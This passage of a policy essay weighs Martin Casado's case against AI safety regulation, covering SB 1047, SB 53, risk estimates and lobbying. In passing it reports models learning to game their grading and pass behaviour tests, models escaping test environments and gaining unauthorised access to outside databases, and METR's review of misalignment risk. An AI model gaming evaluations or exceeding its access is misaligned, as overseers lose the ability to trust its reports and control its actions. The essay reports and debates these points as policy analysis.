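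Labenz agreed that it would be a tragedy if AI were held back as nuclear power was, but he doubted that caution about the largest new models would do that much damage. He had asked the Google researchers behind Med-Gemini, a medical model, whether they could build an AI doctor if Gemini 1.5 Pro were the best model they ever got. They thought they could, though it would take longer. This is a good answer for uses that existing models can serve, but it leaves open what a better model would have discovered.

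Casado then cited the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He said it can change the human genome in ways that children inherit, yet scientists mostly policed themselves, there was little regulation and the tool proved very useful. His account of the history is poor. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable edits, and China jailed the scientist He Jiankui for editing the embryos of twin girls. The first CRISPR treatment approved in America, for sickle cell disease, had to pass clinical trials. These rules govern use, and laboratories remained largely free to develop the tool. But the rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and Casado resists rules of that kind for AI.

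Labenz responded with the example of gene drives. An ordinary gene has about an even chance of passing to each offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it, and one release could alter an entire wild population. Labenz said the only known remedy is to release a second gene drive to counter the first. He argued that the two technologies differ in how far their effects spread, and that people's views on AI depend on which one they think it resembles.

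Casado agreed completely. He accepted that a single mechanism with "massive destructive power" would be different, and said that biology might well have one but that computers did not. He seemed not to notice how much this conceded. No gene drive has caused a disaster, so he was willing to accept a well-understood mechanism as sufficient evidence before any harm occurred. He and Labenz therefore disagree about whether AI has such a mechanism, which is a narrower question than whether precaution is ever justified.

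In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection to the precautionary principle. Acting and failing to act both carry risks, so a strict version of the principle forbids both. A regulator who blocks a new drug may spare some patients its side effects but let others die of the disease. Delaying AI could likewise hold back tools that defenders need against hackers. Sunstein would keep a narrower principle for catastrophic risks that still weighs the downsides of the precautions. Safety advocates can accept that version, but they then have to estimate the probability of catastrophe and can't rely on "better safe than sorry" alone.

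### Unreliable probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves expert judgement, and nobody can check how good a forecaster is at predicting events that have never happened. They add that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject.

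Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument between the groups did little to close the gap.

Some experts have become much more alarmed since. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that some researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify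 slowing development soon.

Christiano's warning doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because even a confident expert's estimate is a judgement that nobody can calibrate. But he gives a mechanism as well as a number, and researchers don't have to agree on the odds of extinction before they look for models that game their grading.

How much the odds matter depends on the policy. As another invented example, suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a figure far too low for extinction. A reporting rule that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. The experts and the superforecasters would both support it, even though their estimates differ eightfold. A halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion and removes half the risk is worth its cost only if the chance is above 20%, so both groups would reject it, though someone as worried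 as Christiano might not.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most persuasive against burdensome measures. They are also right to distrust arguments that treat the possible loss as so vast that even a tiny probability justifies any burden. But their argument is no reason to reject light measures, and they themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

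Casado often argues from the absence of disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* answers with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By then, the whole shuttle fleet had made 24 safe flights. Even if each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A short clean record can rule out very high risks, but it can't distinguish a small risk from a serious one. A clean record is also weaker evidence about AI than about shuttles, because each new model differs from the last.

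*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The three reviewers, who work at METR, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

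Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not redact anything.

Casado can fairly quote the verdict, since independent evaluators found the risk low, but their reasoning supports him less. If the models are safe because they are weak, the finding becomes less reassuring as they get stronger, and METR's own measurements show them getting stronger quickly. Use without incident is some evidence of safety. In March 2026 METR said of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it would have been less confident of a very low risk without weeks of incident-free deployment. But those weeks were evidence about Opus 4.6, and lawmakers have to make rules for models that do not exist yet.

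### Rules that gather evidence

Many people on both sides could accept rules whose main purpose is to produce more evidence. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in a 2025 Science article that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. California's frontier policy report took a similar approach that year under the slogan "trust but verify". Companies would manage the risks, since they have most of the expertise, but they would have to show their evidence and let others check it.

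SB 53 turned part of this into law. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. The law covers several of the fifteen goals in the *Pitfalls* paper, but it does not require independent audits.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, credits California's AI law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois. It also says that dangers that were hypothetical before the law passed are now documented, such as models finding unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. After the law's first year, California is still working out which companies such rules should cover, how detailed their safety plans must be and how officials should sort through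 incident reports. The study recommends better capacity to evaluate models and a plan for AI that automates its own development. California's emergency services office is due to publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, so the public can't yet judge whether the state has learned anything from the reports.

Rules for gathering evidence would help with the second step of Casado's own test, research into what AI adds to existing dangers. Voluntary disclosure has limits. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's acceleration study. A reporting law can also cover companies that would never have invited METR to study them.

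Cotra thinks disclosure alone is not enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or has taught it to pass the tests. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an auditor to prove false.

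## His charge that "doomers" captured lawmakers

Casado says that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is thin, and that many lawmakers took the danger seriously because a small, wealthy group of believers reached them first. His claim about lawmakers could be true whether or not AI is dangerous, but he often treats it as a reason to doubt the danger.

Casado made the charge most fully in August 2024, shortly before California's Assembly voted on SB 1047, in the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. The interviewers were Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, who was then Casado's colleague at a16z and later became a White House adviser on AI. Casado called the bill a "classic Baptist and Bootleggers" case. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws out of conviction, and bootleggers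 gained customers when legal shops closed. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are big companies that expect regulation to hurt smaller rivals.

Casado traced the Baptists' fears to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said he loved the book, but that it described a "platonic ideal of AI" rather than an actual system. In his account, the subject was a lark for rich, smart people until OpenAI's models became impressive, and then people applied their fears about an imagined machine to real ones. He named Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, "to some extent", Reid Hoffman as the movement's funders. He said some of their money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks.

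He has repeated the charge since. According to its notes, Casado, Midha and Torenberg's *The State of American AI Policy* (2025) explains how the debate "got captured by doomerism". In January 2026 he said on AI + a16z that when his firm joined the debate, academia was "basically silent" and venture capitalists had become strangely "anti innovation".

### Who was behind SB 1047

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. KQED reported that the Action Fund is the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's center, so Casado was right that a group devoted to AI risk was behind the bill.

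He was also partly right about the money. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had given the center millions of dollars. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Donors worried about existential risk thus paid for some of the people advising lawmakers. But funding the center is not the same as funding SB 1047, and Casado offered no evidence that Schmidt, Hoffman or Tallinn had financed the bill, or that Schmidt was behind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as he claimed.

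Fear of extinction reached the legislature. The Assembly committee's analysis recommended the bill as a response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". But the committee took those words from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies who were worried about the systems they worked on. Geoffrey Hinton, who endorsed the bill, also pointed to real systems. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, he said nobody training the early versions forty years ago would have predicted how far AI would progress. Bostrom's book influenced many people, but Casado's history leaves out people who were alarmed by the technology itself.

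The other two sponsors fit his account less well. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said in the same press release that it was time to hold "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power". That is an old complaint about corporations, and someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity could share it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists technology companies and labour organisations among the bill's supporters. The bill passed the Senate 32–1 and the Assembly 49–15.

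Casado told Krishnan that Wiener's team had kept the bill "pretty secret until late in process" and that the bill was "a political gambit by one person". In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before introducing the bill, to get early feedback. That year he had also contacted Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that became one of the bill's main opponents. It is also hard to see how the bill could be both one politician's gambit and the work of a movement with billionaire backers.

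### The missing bootleggers

The bootlegger half of the theory is weaker. When Casado got to the bootleggers in the interview, he turned to Wiener, who had no AI company to protect. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but it wasn't sure, which Casado called "mealy mouth". Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill, but he had been warning about AI for a decade.

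Anthropic was Casado's best example of a large company that might be using the bill against small ones. It had proposed amendments that, as he described them, would require developers to make their best efforts on safety. He thought courts would decide what counted as best efforts by looking at what the most careful company did. Since Anthropic spends heavily on safety, a start-up could then be liable for failing to match it. This could happen, and Anthropic later backed the bill's successor, SB 53. But one lukewarm supporter isn't enough to show that large companies were using the bill against small ones.

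His theory fits 2023 better. That November, the Press Herald reported that Microsoft supported licences for AI and that leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had compared AI's risks with pandemics or nuclear weapons. Sceptics in Silicon Valley called the big companies' enthusiasm for regulation a ploy to lock in their lead. Casado said most engineers and founders were a "silent majority" too busy building to lobby. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, regretted not pushing back harder against talk of existential risk. So Casado has a point that his side was slow to organise.

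It was not silent for long, though. The same article quotes Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warning against onerous rules. The following year, more than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Eight California Democrats in Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom about the bill, and a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats lists their names. Casado told Krishnan that academics, students, researchers, founders and investors had joined an "enormous" outcry. He named Fei-Fei Li, Ng and Yann LeCun among the bill's opponents.

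Casado was harder on the academics who disagreed with him, saying that "two Canadian academics", Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, could support the bill without having to live with the consequences. LeCun did not live in California either, but Casado counted his opinion because LeCun worked for Meta, a Californian company. Where scientists live might affect how much weight California's voters give their views on a state law, but it doesn't affect whether an AI model can help someone attack a power grid.

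Donors' motives don't settle that question either. In Yandle's example, someone who wanted to know whether Sunday drinking did any harm would have to study the drinking, not the bootleggers' profits. Knowing who pays for a claim is useful when nobody can check it, and it may help explain which studies exist, since a foundation that fears catastrophe will tend to fund people who look for one. But Moskovitz's funding doesn't make a study wrong, and once the study is public, other researchers can examine its methods.

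### a16z's own campaign

Casado's theory describes his own side at least as well. a16z says in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), its reply to Wiener, that its funds hold stakes in nearly 100 AI development companies. Casado insists that nobody at a16z told him to oppose the bill and that he did it because he loves computer science. He campaigned against restrictions on encryption and the internet as a student, long before he was an investor. He may well be a sincere opponent, or "Baptist" in the theory's terms, but he works for a firm with a bootlegger's financial interest in the result.

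The firm also had good access to lawmakers. Three months after submitting his evidence to the Senate's AI forum, Casado interviewed Senator Todd Young on stage at an a16z summit, in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024). Brice reports that after the veto of SB 1047, Casado told a conference that venture capitalists like him should contribute to the debate without leading it, but that he "was actually driving" the debate on that bill.

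Since then a16z has spent far more on politics. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. He also says that former a16z partners took important government jobs and that the firm successfully pushed for an executive order meant to undermine state AI laws. Johnston wrote this for the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as reckless AI companies, and a16z did not respond to his request for comment. The firm is open about much of its agenda. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), its heads of AI policy and government affairs say they want Washington, among other things, to regulate harmful use instead of model development.

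Opponents of SB 1047 also made misleading or false claims about the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists four subjects they misrepresented: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, what perjury meant, which models needed a "kill switch", and which developers the bill covered. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that a16z said developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text distinguished from certainty.

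The dispute over perjury was less one-sided. Y Combinator said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". That was false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z claimed more narrowly that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new regulator. The bill did then require developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. In its reply to Wiener, a16z objected that executives would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters, so their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, making the certificates useless. The objection was reasonable, and lawmakers removed the perjury provision before the final vote.

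a16z had a weaker case on open models. It warned that the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because nobody can shut down a model that other people have already downloaded. Wiener replied that the requirement had always applied only to models still in a developer's control, and he amended the bill to make this explicit. The Assembly committee agreed with him. Casado's side could still argue that vague liability would discourage companies from releasing open models, but that is a prediction about how cautious the companies' lawyers would be.

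Casado also misinformed lawmakers when he claimed in his Senate statement that AI models were no longer black boxes. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that he later admitted, when pressed, that this was untrue. The site belongs to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of his fiercest opponents. The page also quotes Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false.

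This episode is a good reason to check what Casado says about AI. But his firm's investments don't refute his doubts about catastrophe any more than Moskovitz's donations refute Hendrycks's fears.

### September 2026

Two years after the fight over SB 1047, worry about existential risk had spread beyond specialists. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

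Politicians of very different views were already responding. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Because Hawley was investigating a real incident, it is hard to trace his concern to a philosopher's thought experiment.

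The public was worried too. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a Blue Rose Research poll with about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has accused it of asking leading questions in its AI polling. Different wording might produce a lower figure, but it would have to be far lower before Casado could say that only a small faction is worried.

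Casado could answer that a small group can persuade a large one, and that Coxon and Hubinger both come from the world he blames for spreading the fear. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal described the polling as a year's worth of changing attitudes in a week. When opinion moves that fast after a few viral posts, the people who wrote them probably had some influence. But Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, when few people outside the field paid attention. Newton's explanation is that AI seemed less serious then. By 2026, models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations, and the public had turned against AI more generally.

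"Captured" is also a poor description of Washington. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War all dismissed the idea that AI was escaping human control, and the Sanders–Casar bill's chances of becoming law were unclear. Franzen, a journalist who says he votes Democrat and has taken no money from generative AI companies, agreed with Trump that extinction was unlikely. He thinks an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and he worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. Neither the poll nor Trump's confidence is evidence about what AI systems can do.

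In the 2024 interview, Casado asked why people who feared AI so much went to work for the companies building it. He was talking about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read essay predicting rapid progress. Casado said anyone who believed in the danger should stay away from "the number one organization that actually caused this". Coxon has now resigned, as Casado thought a sincere believer should, while Hubinger has stayed. Resigning may be a sign of sincerity, but Coxon could still be mistaken about the risk, and Hubinger could be right about it even if his reasons for staying are poor.
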